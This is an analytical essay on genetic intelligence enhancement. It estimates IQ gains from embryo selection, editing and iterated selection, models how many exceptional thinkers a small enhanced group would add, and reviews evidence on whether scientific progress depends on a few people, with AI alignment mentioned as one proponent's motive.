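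A typical IVF cycle produces about five viable embryos rather than ten, which lowers the expected gain from 7.3 points to 5.5. Many embryos then fail to implant or are miscarried, so the parents are in effect choosing the best of those that would survive. If each embryo had a 40% chance of becoming a baby, whatever its score, the average gain would fall to 4.6 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five.

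Gwern modelled IVF for two groups of patients, accounting for the number of eggs doctors collected and the losses from abnormalities, freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage. The expected gain from the 2016 score, 3 points with ten embryos, fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. A 2026 score would raise these to roughly 1 and 1.7. A younger couple who froze dozens of embryos could expect a much larger gain, but collecting enough eggs would require several rounds of hormone injections and surgery.

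Scores also predict less well within families. Parents who pass on favourable variants also tend to provide more books, money and schooling, and a score partly reflects this advantage. But siblings share the advantage, so it doesn't help in choosing between embryos. For one of the strongest scores, the effect among siblings is about 12% smaller than among unrelated people. The calculation above already allows for this. Using the higher, population-wide correlation would overstate the gain.

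The loss across ancestries can be larger. Researchers develop most scores with data from people of European descent. Many variants in a score have no effect themselves but usually occur together with a nearby variant that does, and how often they do differs between populations. The same strong score has about 66% of its usual effect in African Americans and 59% in East Asian Americans, though the second figure comes from a small sample. The best of ten embryos would then gain 4.8 points in the first group and 4.3 in the second.

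All of these figures are averages, and individual children will vary around them. Even with a score that explains 20% of the variance in IQ, the 95% range for a child's IQ extends about 26 points either side of the prediction. Karavani and colleagues checked this kind of uncertainty for height, in real families with an average of ten grown children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families.

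Nobody has measured the gain in adults who were selected as embryos. According to Gwern, the first baby selected on several traits was born in mid-2020 and is now about six. The evidence is instead that the scores predict differences between ordinary siblings. This is good evidence for a gain of a few points, because selection only chooses among children the couple could have had anyway.

#### What the companies claim

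Heliospect Genomics charged $50,000 to test 100 embryos and claimed a gain of six IQ points, according to *Increase a baby's IQ 6+ points by… testing the embryo?* (Basile, 2024). The online essay *How to Make Superbabies* put the gain from the company's service at 3 to 7 points, depending mostly on the number of embryos. These claims are plausible before accounting for losses, since the strong score in the table would give a gain of 3 to 7 points with two to nine embryos.

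A much larger figure appeared in November 2026. According to the headline of InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026), Nucleus Genomics, which is backed by Peter Thiel's investment firm Founders Fund, says its AI picks the child with 14 more IQ points. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) instead describes a projected difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos.

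If 14.3 points is the gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos, the gain from selection is about half that, or 7 points, because parents who skip selection can expect an average embryo. Seven points is almost exactly what the formula gives for a strong current score. If 14.3 points were the gain itself, the score would have to explain 77% of the variance in IQ. That is close to the highest estimates for all genetic effects combined, so the first reading is far more likely.

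The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics warned that polygenic embryo screening is moving ahead without evidence, InfoVaticana reported. Geneticists have told Nucleus that its IQ predictions have low accuracy, and Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* called the company's $5,999 "genetic optimization" service marketing that tramples over legitimate science. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, which tested breast cancer scores in families and embryos, recommends against routinely using polygenic screening on its own, partly because its long-term effects on children are unknown.

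The critics and the companies agree on how to calculate the gain. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, uses the variation among siblings and the score's accuracy within families, as the formula above does. "Low accuracy" and "7 points on average" can both be true. Even if a score is nearly useless for forecasting one child's IQ, selecting embryos with it can still raise the average of a thousand children.

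### Editing embryos

Selection can only choose among the variants that the parents pass on. Editing could add variants that neither parent has, so in principle the parents' genes don't limit the gain. The older form of CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, cuts both strands of DNA. Early embryos are bad at repairing such cuts and can lose long stretches of DNA or a whole chromosome. A newer tool, the base editor, nicks one strand and changes a single DNA letter.

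In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported a large improvement in the safety of embryo editing (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*). In newly fertilised eggs, they edited genes that affect cholesterol and haemoglobin. They found no large deletions, and the two targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 cells they checked. When they injected the editor as a protein, 8 of 25 embryos reached the later stages of early development, compared with none of 19 when they injected it as RNA.

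The editing was still uneven. In one set of 77 cells from 13 embryos, 61% had the intended change on both copies of the gene, 23% had it on one copy and 16% had no change. Seven of the nine embryos tested for mosaicism were mosaics, meaning their cells carried different versions of the edited gene. Later that month the University of Cambridge announced, in *First use of precision editing to study human embryo development* (2026), that scientists had used base editing to learn what a gene does in human embryos. Neither project tried to change intelligence.

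Egli told Zimmer that one embryo could probably take edits to three or four genes, "maybe even five". If each edit added 0.3 IQ points, a made-up but fairly typical effect for a common variant, five edits would add 1.5 points, less than choosing the better of two embryos would. At that rate, a gain of 30 points would take 100 edits.

Errors also compound as the number of edits grows. If each of five edits independently reached both copies in 61% of cells, only 8% of cells would have all five. With 100 edits, even a 99% success rate for each would leave 37% of cells with the full set. Editors would need to become far more reliable and make many more changes at once.

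Editing also has to target the variant that causes the effect, while selection doesn't. An embryo inherits DNA in long pieces, so selection works even if the score has identified a neighbouring variant that has no effect itself. Editing only that neighbour achieves nothing. Gwern makes this point too, and notes that researchers generally don't know which variants are causal.

Some geneticists still see the June experiment as a step towards enhancement. "The cat's out of the bag," Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, said in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. Nucleus will support the next stage of Egli's research. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley, told Zimmer that screening embryos makes much more sense than editing them, since IVF has worked safely about 15 million times. That is a strong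 argument when the aim is to avoid a disease, but a weaker one for anyone who wants abilities that no embryo in the clinic has.

### Repeated selection with laboratory-grown eggs and sperm

The main limit on selection is the number of eggs, and stem cells could remove it. If a laboratory could turn skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, a couple might choose among 500 embryos. The 2026 score would then give a gain of about 14 points. Gwern expected this approach to give 1 to 2 standard deviations in practice.

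Repeating the process would do much more. Shulman and Bostrom's version, iterated embryo selection, works like this:

1. Read the DNA of a set of embryos and keep those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and grow these into eggs and sperm, in six months or less.
3. Combine eggs and sperm from different embryos to make a new set.
4. Repeat as often as needed, and implant embryos only from the final round.

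Each round is a generation of breeding that doesn't require the embryos to grow into adults. If every round gained as much as choosing the best of ten embryos does now, five rounds would add about 37 points and ten would add 73. With the predictor that Shulman and Bostrom assumed, five rounds would add 58. The real gains would be lower, because the embryos become more alike, which leaves less to choose from, and because the score becomes less accurate as each round reshuffles the DNA.

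Inbreeding is another problem, so the programme would need many donors or would have to use part of its selection to remove harmful recessive variants. The children would also have less genetic connection to the people raising them. Gwern put the cost at $1 million to $100 million, which would probably rule out a separate programme for each couple. A government or foundation could afford a small programme, since one set of final embryos could supply many families.

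Benson-Tilsen prefers a related method that repeats the selection on cells, without making an embryo each time. He estimates that it could cost very roughly $100,000 and take a few months, if someone learns to start meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, in cells that keep growing in a dish. But eggs and sperm also carry chemical marks that control which genes are active, and if these are wrong, development fails even when the DNA sequence is right. He calls getting these marks right the main bottleneck. EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* also identifies growing eggs and sperm from stem cells as the chief technical obstacle.

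Cloning would not require a predictor, because a clone of an exceptionally able person would have all of that person's genetic variants, including those no study has found. Gwern puts the possible gain at 3 to 4 SD over an average child. The clone would probably be less able than the donor, because luck and upbringing also contributed to the donor's ability. Many countries ban human cloning, and scientists have done little research on it. Cloning also can't produce anyone with better genes than the best living donor.

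### Benson-Tilsen's case for +7 SD

Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people who are 7 SD above average (an IQ of 205). He believes AGI will destroy most of what people could value in the future unless someone works out how to make it safely. He thinks this requires solving philosophical problems that nobody now alive can solve in the few decades available. The world should already have about eight people at +6 SD, so he aims for +7 SD, which about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. The expected number alive today is 0.01. He aims no higher because each further departure from the way people naturally come into being adds risk.

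The weakest step in this argument seems to be its estimate of how much ability the problem needs. The eight people at +6 SD may be farmers or children, and nothing suggests that they have all spent a career on AI safety, so their failure to solve the problem is poor evidence that +6 SD is too low. The target is a safety margin over the most able people anyone knows about. An ability of +5 SD might be enough, but it's also possible that no level would be.

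His estimate of the achievable gain is also lower than the target. He assumes selection strong enough to raise the polygenic score by 10 of its own SDs. A score that explains about a ninth of the variance in IQ has a correlation of 1/3 with it, so IQ would rise by about 3.3 SD, or 50 points. With average donors, a gain of 7 SD in IQ would require raising that score by 21 SD, and the best score available in 2026 would still have to rise by about 16 SD. Donors with favourable genes or a better predictor would reduce the required increase.

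Nobody has ever had a score anywhere near +16 SD, so the calculation depends on small effects still adding up far outside the observed range. Within that range they add up quite well. In 2014, one commenter on *SRG 4* objected that a variant's effect depends on which other variants are present, and another replied that simple addition explains most of the genetic variation anyway. Karavani and colleagues mention an extraordinarily tall basketball player whose score for height was more than 4 SD above average, so the effects seem to add up at least that far out.

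Adding more variants that raise a trait can't keep raising it at the same rate indefinitely. Suppose 10,000 variants affect a trait equally, and each has two equally common versions. The best possible genome would then put the trait 141 genetic SDs above average. For height, that would mean a person about nine metres tall, who could not stand up. The gains must start to shrink somewhere between a basketball player's height and nine metres. Animal breeders have pushed traits many SDs beyond where they started, which suggests that gains can continue for a long way before they shrink. But chickens bred for fast growth often have bad legs and weak hearts.

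Among ordinary people, higher intelligence scores go with slightly fewer symptoms of attention disorders and psychosis, and somewhat better health. But most of those people score within 2 or 3 SD of the average, so the findings are less reassuring about the side effects of a larger increase. The risk also depends on how far Algernon's law applies. If evolution left many harmful variants in place because it couldn't remove them all, removing more should be fairly safe. But if evolution didn't raise intelligence further because doing so had harmful side effects, a large increase could bring those side effects.

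Strong selection would also exaggerate any fault in the measurement. One of the leading scores is designed mainly to predict results on a test of 13 verbal and numerical questions that takes a few minutes. Such a test can't detect good judgement or taste in problems, which probably matters little for a gain of 7 points. But after a gain of 105 points, the children might be extraordinarily good at short puzzles and less exceptional at the philosophy that Benson-Tilsen wants them to do. He accepts that IQ is a very imperfect measure but thinks it is good enough for this purpose.

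These doubts are much weaker for smaller gains. A gain of 30 points would require raising the best 2026 score by about 4.5 SD, which is not far beyond the basketball player's score for height. If the parents were at +2 or +3 SD, their children could reach +4 or +5, and some people alive today function well at that level.

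## How many exceptional thinkers a small enhanced group adds

Suppose that making progress on some hard problem takes an IQ of 175, which is 5 standard deviations (SD) above the mean. If IQ follows the bell curve that far out, about 2,350 of the world's 8.2 billion people have an IQ above 175. Now suppose one million people chosen at random each gain 3 SD. About one in 44 of them started above +2 SD and would now be above +5 SD. That is about 22,750 people, nearly ten times as many as the whole world had before.

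A gain of 1 SD would put far fewer people above +5 SD. Only those who started above +4 would get there, and a random million people includes about 32 of them. To produce 22,750 people above +5, a 1 SD method would have to reach about 720 million people, nearly the population of Europe.

The general formula is:

number above the line = N × Q(T − g)

N is the number of people enhanced, T is the threshold for counting as an exceptional thinker, and g is the gain from enhancement. T and g are both in standard deviations (SDs). Q(x) is the share of people who are more than x SDs above average.

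| Who gains, and how much | People put above +4 SD | People put above +5 SD |
|---|---|---|
| One million random people, 1 SD | 1,350 | 32 |
| One million random people, 2 SD | 22,750 | 1,350 |
| One million random people, 3 SD | 159,000 | 22,750 |
| Everyone, 0.2 SD | 334,000 | 4,150 |
| For comparison: already above the line | 260,000 | 2,350 |

The advantage of a strong method depends heavily on the threshold for counting someone as exceptional. At +4 SD, a 1 SD method has to reach 118 times as many people as a 3 SD method to produce the same number of exceptional thinkers. Matching one million people enhanced by 3 SD would take roughly the population of Japan. The ratio rises to about 700 at +5 SD and 4,700 at +6 SD.

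The table also compares a large gain for a few with a tiny gain for everyone. Raising everyone by 0.2 SD, or 3 IQ points, adds less than a fifth as many people above +5 SD as raising a million people by 3 SD, but twice as many above +4 SD. The two programmes add equal numbers above about +4.3 SD, an IQ of 165. The better choice therefore depends on whether the hard problems take an IQ of 160, which favours the tiny gain for everyone, or 175, which favours the large gain for a few, and IQ tests can barely distinguish these levels.

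Nobody has a way to raise everyone by 3 points, but a programme against iodine deficiency would come fairly close for a large group. According to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, nearly two billion people had too little iodine in 2007, and adding it to salt costs a few cents per person per year. Suppose the deficiency lowers their average score by 3 points, and that they would otherwise match everyone else. A generation that grew up with enough iodine would contain about 370 more people above +5, though most of the benefit would go to the rest of the two billion.

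### Where the arithmetic is weakest

The figure of 22,750 is more reliable than the others because it depends on the share of people above +2 SD, which test-makers can count. The figures of 32 and 2,350 depend on the shares above +4 and +5 SD, which come from extending the curve. If five times as many people were above +4 SD as the formula predicts, a 1 SD gain would put 158 of the million above +5 SD, and the ratio of 22,750 to that number would fall from about 700 to 144.

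The arithmetic also gives everyone the same gain. If gains averaged 1 SD but varied between people with an SD of 0.5, about 170 people would cross the +5 line. But a method might help very able people less. If people near the top gained only half as much as everyone else, a nominal 1 SD gain would take about three people over the line. This would reduce the number crossing with the 3 SD method much less, because most of the people it takes over the line start between +2 and +3.

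The biggest assumption is that nobody below +5 can help with the work. If less able people can also contribute, counting only those above +5 overstates the value of a strong method.

Suppose instead that each extra SD multiplies a person's research output by b. The extra output from a 3 SD gain is then b² + b + 1 times that from a 1 SD gain.

| How research output depends on ability | People a 1 SD method must reach to match one person raised by 3 SD |
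|---|---|
| Each SD adds the same amount | 3 |
| Each SD triples output | 13 |
| Each SD multiplies output by ten | 111 |
| Only people above +5 SD contribute | 718 |

If each standard deviation (SD) of ability triples a person's output, raising everyone by 0.2 SD increases the world's total output by 25%, while raising a random million people by 3 SD increases it by 0.3%. If instead only people above +5 SD count, raising the million adds more than five times as many of them as raising everyone does. People who agree on how much each programme raises ability could therefore still disagree about which to fund, because they differ on how ability translates into output.

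### When the recipients are already able

The first people to use an enhancement probably won't be a random sample. If all of the million started above +2 SD, a 3 SD gain would take all of them above +5 SD, and a 1 SD gain would take about 1,400 above it. Both figures are 44 times as high as for a random sample, so the ratio between them stays the same.

A smaller gain can produce more exceptional thinkers than a larger one if the people who receive it are already far above average. About 260,000 people are already above +4 SD, and a 1 SD gain would put all of them above +5. That is more than ten times as many as a 3 SD gain would put there from a million people chosen at random. But the method would have to work on adults, and someone would have to find these people, most of whom have probably never taken a test that could identify them.

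With embryos, clinics can choose only the parents, and very able parents tend to have children who are closer to the average than the parents are. How much closer depends on narrow-sense heritability, the share of a trait's variation that comes from the added effects of individual genes. Bostrom puts it at 0.3 to 0.5 for IQ. At 0.5, the children of two parents at +2 SD would average +1 SD without any enhancement.

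A million such children would include about 670 above +5 SD after a 1 SD gain and 142,500 after a 3 SD gain. These are 21 times and six times as many, respectively, as the same gains would produce in a random million. The larger gain still produces about 210 times as many as the smaller one, a lower ratio than in a random million.

### Shulman and Bostrom's scenarios

Shulman and Bostrom also considered how embryo selection might affect society at different levels of adoption. Their scenarios, which Bostrom's book reproduces, combine three levels of adoption with four strengths of selection. The table paraphrases each one.

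| Adoption | Best of 2 embryos (4 points) | Best of 10 (12 points) | Best of 100 (19 points) | Iterated selection (100+ points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal fertility practice, about 0.25% | Negligible for a generation; the controversy matters more than the direct effects | Negligible for a generation; the controversy matters more than the direct effects | The enhanced are a noticeable minority in the most intellectually selective jobs | The enhanced dominate elite science, law, medicine and engineering; perhaps an "Intellectual Renaissance" |
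| Elite advantage, 10% | Slight cognitive effect in the first generation; selection for other traits as well gives a minority a perceptible advantage | A large fraction of Harvard undergraduates are enhanced; their second generation dominates intellectually demanding professions | The enhanced dominate science, law, medicine and engineering in the first generation | "Posthumanity" |
| New normal, over 90% | Far fewer children have learning disabilities; by the second generation, more than twice as many people exceed high IQ thresholds | Education and income grow substantially; the second generation has many times more people at the top | IQs typical of eminent scientists are at least 10 times as common in the first generation and thousands of times in the second | "Posthumanity" |

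"Posthumanity" here means a society whose members have abilities far beyond those of any human today.

The tail formula roughly matches most of these judgements. At 0.25% adoption, with parents choosing the best of 100 embryos, enhanced people would make up 7% of those above +3 SD in their generation and 19% of those above +4 SD, which fits "a noticeable minority". At 10% adoption, with parents choosing the best of ten, they would make up about a third of those above +2 SD and half of those above +3 SD, so they could plausibly be a large fraction of Harvard undergraduates.

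Some of the entries for near-universal adoption look less exact. Choosing the better of two embryos should more than double the number of people above +3 in the first generation, so Shulman and Bostrom were cautious in placing the doubling in the second. But "thousands of times" is at the high end. If the gains from two generations of best-of-100 selection added up fully, people above +4 would become about 1,900 times as common, and people above +3 only about 200 times.

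The first row is the most relevant to a small group. Adoption is 0.25% in every column, but the outcome ranges from negligible to domination of the elite professions. If only one child in ten thousand, a twenty-fifth of that share, came from iterated selection and gained 100 IQ points, these children would still make up about three quarters of the people in their generation above +4 standard deviations. With the 50-point gain that Benson-Tilsen thinks achievable, they would make up 44%, and with best-of-100 selection, about 1%.

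The column headings are based on a much better genetic predictor than anyone has. With the strongest predictor available in 2026, choosing the best of 100 embryos gains about as much as Shulman and Bostrom assumed for the best of ten, so for now the best-of-ten column is a better guide to choosing from 100.

Parents may also want to select for other traits. Bostrom mentions health, beauty, personality and athleticism. If parents give equal weight to four unrelated traits that they can predict equally well, the gain in each is half what it would be from selecting for that trait alone. Halving a gain of 18.8 IQ points to 9.4 cuts the number of children above +4 standard deviations by a factor of eight. This matters less for iterated selection, which is powerful enough to improve several traits at once.

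### How many people would use it

A 2004 poll cited in Bostrom's book found that 68% of Americans approved of selecting embryos to avoid a fatal childhood disease and 58% to avoid cancer in adulthood, but only 28% approved of selecting for "strength or intelligence". Support for selecting for strength or intelligence was about ten points lower among women than men, which matters because women go through the egg collection and the pregnancy.

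The most detailed evidence comes from *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (Meyer, Tan and colleagues, 2023), which reports a 2022 survey of 6,823 Americans. Each person was randomly assigned questions about embryo screening, gene editing or courses for the SAT, an American college admissions test. In the questions, each service would raise a child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%.

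| Service | No moral objection | Average stated chance of using it | More likely than not to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing | 41% | 34% | 28% |
| Embryo screening | 58% | 43% | 38% |
| SAT course | 76% | 69% | 68% |

These figures are surprisingly high for such a small benefit, but people were told to assume the service was free and safe, and that they were already using IVF. An article on the Center for Genetics and Society's website, *Imagine you could select your future child based on likely intelligence*, points out that a sensible person would ask about the cost and risk, and whether they would go through IVF if they didn't otherwise need it.

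If 3% of births in a country came from IVF and 38% of those parents used screening, adoption would be about 1.1% of births. This is above the level in Shulman and Bostrom's marginal practice scenario but far below the 10% in their elite scenario. To reach 10%, many fertile couples would have to choose IVF, with its injections and surgery, for a benefit that mostly appears decades later.

Results in other surveys depend on the question. *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits* (Awad, Colombatto and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of 1,467 Americans supported testing embryos for traits such as antisocial behaviour or low intelligence, though more were willing to test for diseases. When participants had to choose an embryo to implant, they used medical and non-medical information to a similar extent. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute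 (2026), the journal accepted the study's design and hypotheses before data collection, so the team couldn't adjust them to suit the results. However, avoiding low intelligence is more like avoiding a disease than trying for a genius is.

The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative American think tank that wants Congress to ban or regulate such screening, found less enthusiasm in a YouGov survey of 1,100 people. *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025) reports that only a small minority want to use it, but EPPC expects that share to grow if the practice becomes normal and cheaper. EPPC's political aims are a reason to be cautious about its framing, but its finding is compatible with Meyer's, because its respondents weren't asked to imagine that they were already having IVF.

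#### Would early users persuade everyone else?

The usual reason to expect rapid growth is the history of IVF. Bostrom writes that a few years before the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in 1978, only 18% of Americans said they would use IVF to treat infertility. Shortly after her birth, 53% said they would. Meyer and colleagues describe a similar change, from majority opposition in a 1969 poll to over 60% support a month after the birth. In their own survey, only 6% called IVF morally wrong.

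The shift is large, but some of it may have come before Louise Brown's birth, since the earlier poll took place nine years before it and American attitudes to sex and family changed a great deal in that period. IVF also gave infertile couples a child they could not otherwise have, while embryo selection gives couples who could have a child anyway a slightly different one. And although a healthy baby was enough to prove that IVF worked, there will be very little evidence that selecting embryos with high IQ scores works until the children grow up.

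Bostrom expects competition to help enhancement spread. Once parents see enhanced children filling the places at elite schools, they may want the same for their own, and countries that hold back may fear falling behind. He thinks attitudes could change in as little as a decade once the benefit is clear.

Meyer and colleagues tested a mild version of this by telling some people that one in ten parents used embryo screening and others that nine in ten did. The share willing to use it was only 5 percentage points higher in the second group. At that rate, each 10-point rise in adoption would persuade fewer than one more person in a hundred, far too few for adoption to sustain its own growth. Seeing their own child lose a school place to an enhanced child might persuade parents more than a number in a survey does.

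Abler families may also be more likely to use embryo screening. People with a degree put their chance of using it at 48% on average, compared with 40% for people without one. In the 2004 poll, the most educated were slightly less supportive than the least educated, so this pattern may be recent or may depend on the question. An 8-point gap in willingness would shift the children's average starting point only a little, and the cost of IVF would probably shift it more.

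For a small programme, though, public opinion matters mainly because it shapes the law. Meyer and colleagues note that some 70 countries don't permit editing embryos that will become children. Where a method is legal, a programme that needs a thousand births doesn't need the 99% of parents who would refuse. Bostrom also considers a state that clones exceptionally talented people and pays surrogate mothers to carry them, which would not depend on demand from ordinary parents. Low demand is a serious obstacle only for methods with effects so weak that they need hundreds of millions of users.

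Benson-Tilsen gives a different reason for concentrating on strong methods. In *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, he says weak methods would be "fantastic", but that the hard part is having good reason to think a method raises general intelligence at all. Anyone who has such a reason can probably develop the method into a strong one. This seems right for genetics, since the same predictor can be used to choose between two embryos or to guide ten rounds of selection. It seems wrong for iodine, which has no further benefit once it has corrected a deficiency.

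### One genius or many

Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a goal of many people at +7 SD. One commenter objected that a single such person would probably be enough to put humanity on a path to success. The commenter thought this person would more likely find a way to move civilisation onto a better course than build a safe superintelligence directly.

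The commenter's main example was Einstein, who they thought found general relativity perhaps three times faster than the rest of physics would have. They doubted that a large effort like the Manhattan Project would have helped, because few people understood the theory even after Einstein published it. They thought alignment was the same kind of problem. They also suspected that people above about +6.3 SD could greatly improve their own ways of thinking, but admitted that they couldn't defend this well and knew of nobody who had done it.

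Benson-Tilsen agreed that peak problem-solving ability matters a great deal, but gave several reasons for wanting more than one such person:

- One person has roughly one thread of attention, one pair of eyes and one pair of hands.
- Better ways of thinking are hard to pass on, so one person's improvements may not help anybody else.
- A supergenius might not want to work on the problem, and forcing them would be wrong.
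- Nobody seems close to solving alignment, so humanity needs "lots of lottery tickets".
- Many geniuses working together have a kind of power that one lacks, and here he cited the Manhattan Project himself.

The commenter and Benson-Tilsen both think that solving alignment takes ability above some threshold, but they disagree about whether that is enough. The commenter thinks the hard part is having the right idea, and that one person far enough above the threshold can probably have it. Benson-Tilsen thinks that being above the threshold only makes success possible, and that the work also takes luck, willingness and many people.

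Let w be the chance that a person at this level chooses to work on alignment, and s the chance that they succeed if they do. If N such people act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − ws)^N. If w is 50% and s is 20%, one person has a 10% chance, ten have a 65% chance, and it takes 22 to reach 90%. The commenter's "probably" is right for a single person only if ws is above 50%. That seems optimistic even for someone of extraordinary ability, partly because they may prefer to work on something else.

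The commenter had a partial answer to the point about willingness, because their scale measured sanity and drive as well as IQ. Somebody at +7 on that scale would work hard on something. But drive doesn't determine what a person works on, and including it makes the scale even harder to connect to test scores or genes. The commenter guessed that +6.5 on their scale was about the same as Benson-Tilsen's +7, so some of the disagreement may be about what the numbers mean.

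The lottery-ticket argument is also limited, because it works best if people fail independently of one another. If there is a 30% chance that no human at +7 could solve alignment, no number of people at +7 can raise the chance of success above 70%. People raised in one programme, perhaps from closely related embryos and with the same teachers, might also share blind spots, so a hundred of them could be worth far fewer than a hundred independent attempts.

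Which enhancements would be enough also depends on how many exceptional thinkers are needed. A method that adds 3 SD, given to random people, would have to reach about 32,000 of them to produce one person at +7 SD on average, with a 37% chance of producing none. Producing a thousand such people would take 32 million recipients. A 5 SD method would need about 44,000 recipients to produce a thousand, while a 1 SD method would need a billion to produce even one.

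## Evidence on whether progress depends on a few people or on the many

The number of people above +5 SD matters only if they can do work that others can't, or do it much sooner. There are no enhanced adults to study, so the evidence comes from naturally very able people, from scientific fields that lost their leading figures, and from countries with different mixes of skills.

### How unequal research output is

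In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers individual chemists and physicists had published. He found that the number of people with n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n², which is now called Lotka's law. For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two and one with ten. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, 61% of authors write only one, and the 6% who write ten or more produce 45% of the papers.

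These counts don't show why some people publish so much more than others. Those who publish more may be more capable, but they may also have had early luck that brought them money and students, or they may run a laboratory and put their names on everything it publishes.

The physicist William Shockley found a similar spread in 1957. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. Shockley thought this was because publishing a paper requires many separate abilities, such as finding a good problem, recognising a result and persisting through criticism, and their effects multiply. Someone 50% better than a colleague at each of eight abilities would then publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

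If Shockley was right, an enhancement that improved only one of his eight factors by 50% would raise people's output by only 50%. AI Impacts points out that large gaps in performance may come from learning or non-cognitive skills rather than general ability.

### Whether early ability predicts later discoveries

Studies of famous scientists leave out equally able people who achieved nothing. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, avoided this by following all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, between 1981 and 2000. The contest has six problems worth a total of 42 points.

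Among people from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.3% more citations. Compounded over one standard deviation (11 points), that is a third more papers and nearly 60% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones.

The gap was wider for the highest achievements. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with a PhD from a top-ten mathematics department. That ratio is uncertain, because only about nine contestants (0.2%) had won the medal. All the contestants were exceptional for their age, so the results make it less likely that extra ability stops mattering above some level.

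An American project, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, found something similar across a wider range of careers. Since the early 1970s it has given college admissions tests to children of about 12 and followed the high scorers for decades. Even within the top 1%, the highest-scoring quarter earned more doctorates and patents than the lowest-scoring quarter. Their choice of field depended partly on whether their mathematical or verbal score was higher.

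Neither project changed anyone's ability, so neither can show that raising it would have the same effect. A high Olympiad score also reflects practice and a love of mathematics, which an enhancement might not supply. Only about 22% of the contestants earned a PhD in mathematics. Contestants from low-income countries published 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than those from rich countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule could not tell how much of this gap came from worse universities, the pull of better-paid work or different interests.

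Their figures also suggest that searching for able people could be a cheaper way than enhancement to get more exceptional mathematicians. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's people but won 64% of the gold medals. If the rest of the world produced people of that standard at the same rate, there would be about four times as many as there are now. This is probably an overestimate, because each country can send only six contestants, so a large country such as India may have many people of gold-medal standard who never compete. Still, the gap gives some support to Yudkowsky's suggestion that such a search might do more good than enhancement.

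### What happens when leading scientists disappear

If progress depends heavily on a few people, losing them should slow it. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studies 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research. It compares the later output of their coauthors with that of similar researchers whose eminent coauthors lived. The deaths reduced the coauthors' quality-adjusted output by a lasting 5 to 8%.

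The stars who died had an average of 47 coauthors each in the data, so their coauthors' combined loss was roughly the output of two to four average coauthors, on top of the loss of the star's own work. Coauthors who worked on topics similar to the star's lost more, while coauthors of stars with good connections to funding bodies did not lose more than others. This suggests that the coauthors mainly lost a source of ideas.

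A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), found that whole fields recovered after losing an eminent scientist. It covered more than 34,000 small fields, and compared those that had lost one of 452 eminent scientists with similar fields whose leading scientists had lived. Papers by the dead scientists' collaborators fell by 20.7%, but papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, which fully made up for the fall within five years.

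The newcomers mostly came from other fields and did not build on the star's work. Their contributions were also unusually good. The number of papers among the most cited 1% rose by 38%, while the number with few citations did not clearly change. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their control of grants or journals to keep people out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist, although in some fields the star's surviving collaborators limited entry.

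Enhanced researchers could have the same effect. If they dominated alignment research, ordinary researchers with a different approach might not bother to try it, especially if everyone assumed that the enhanced researchers must be right. The enhanced group would then contribute less to the field than its own output suggests.

These studies can't show what a field would lose without any stars, since each field lost only one. Their definition of eminence is also quite broad. The 452 came from a list that included about 5% of the American academics in these fields, so most were probably far more ordinary than someone at +5 SD. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the results to fields organised differently, such as pure mathematics, where teams are tiny, or particle physics, where they are huge.

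#### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists. Some university departments lost many of their best people and others lost nobody. Allied bombing later destroyed the buildings of some departments but not others. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) used both events to compare the value of scientists and buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings and equipment. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the drop in output from losing scientists persisted.

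According to a summary of the study on an LSE blog, losing the best scientists did the most damage, but this historical result may not apply today because research relies much more on expensive equipment. This matters for AI, where a brilliant researcher without computing power may be unable to test an idea. Many of the dismissed scientists also continued their work in Britain or America, so others gained part of what their departments lost.

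In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger studied scientists at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found that even very good scientists had no effect on the productivity of others in their department. An earlier version of the paper found a strong effect on PhD students and on coauthors elsewhere. Enhanced people would therefore probably raise other people's output mainly by teaching them or writing papers with them.

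### The ordinary work behind discoveries

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in 1930 that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of mediocre people. This became known as the Ortega hypothesis. On this view, eminent scientists depend on thousands of others who make routine measurements and eliminate wrong answers.

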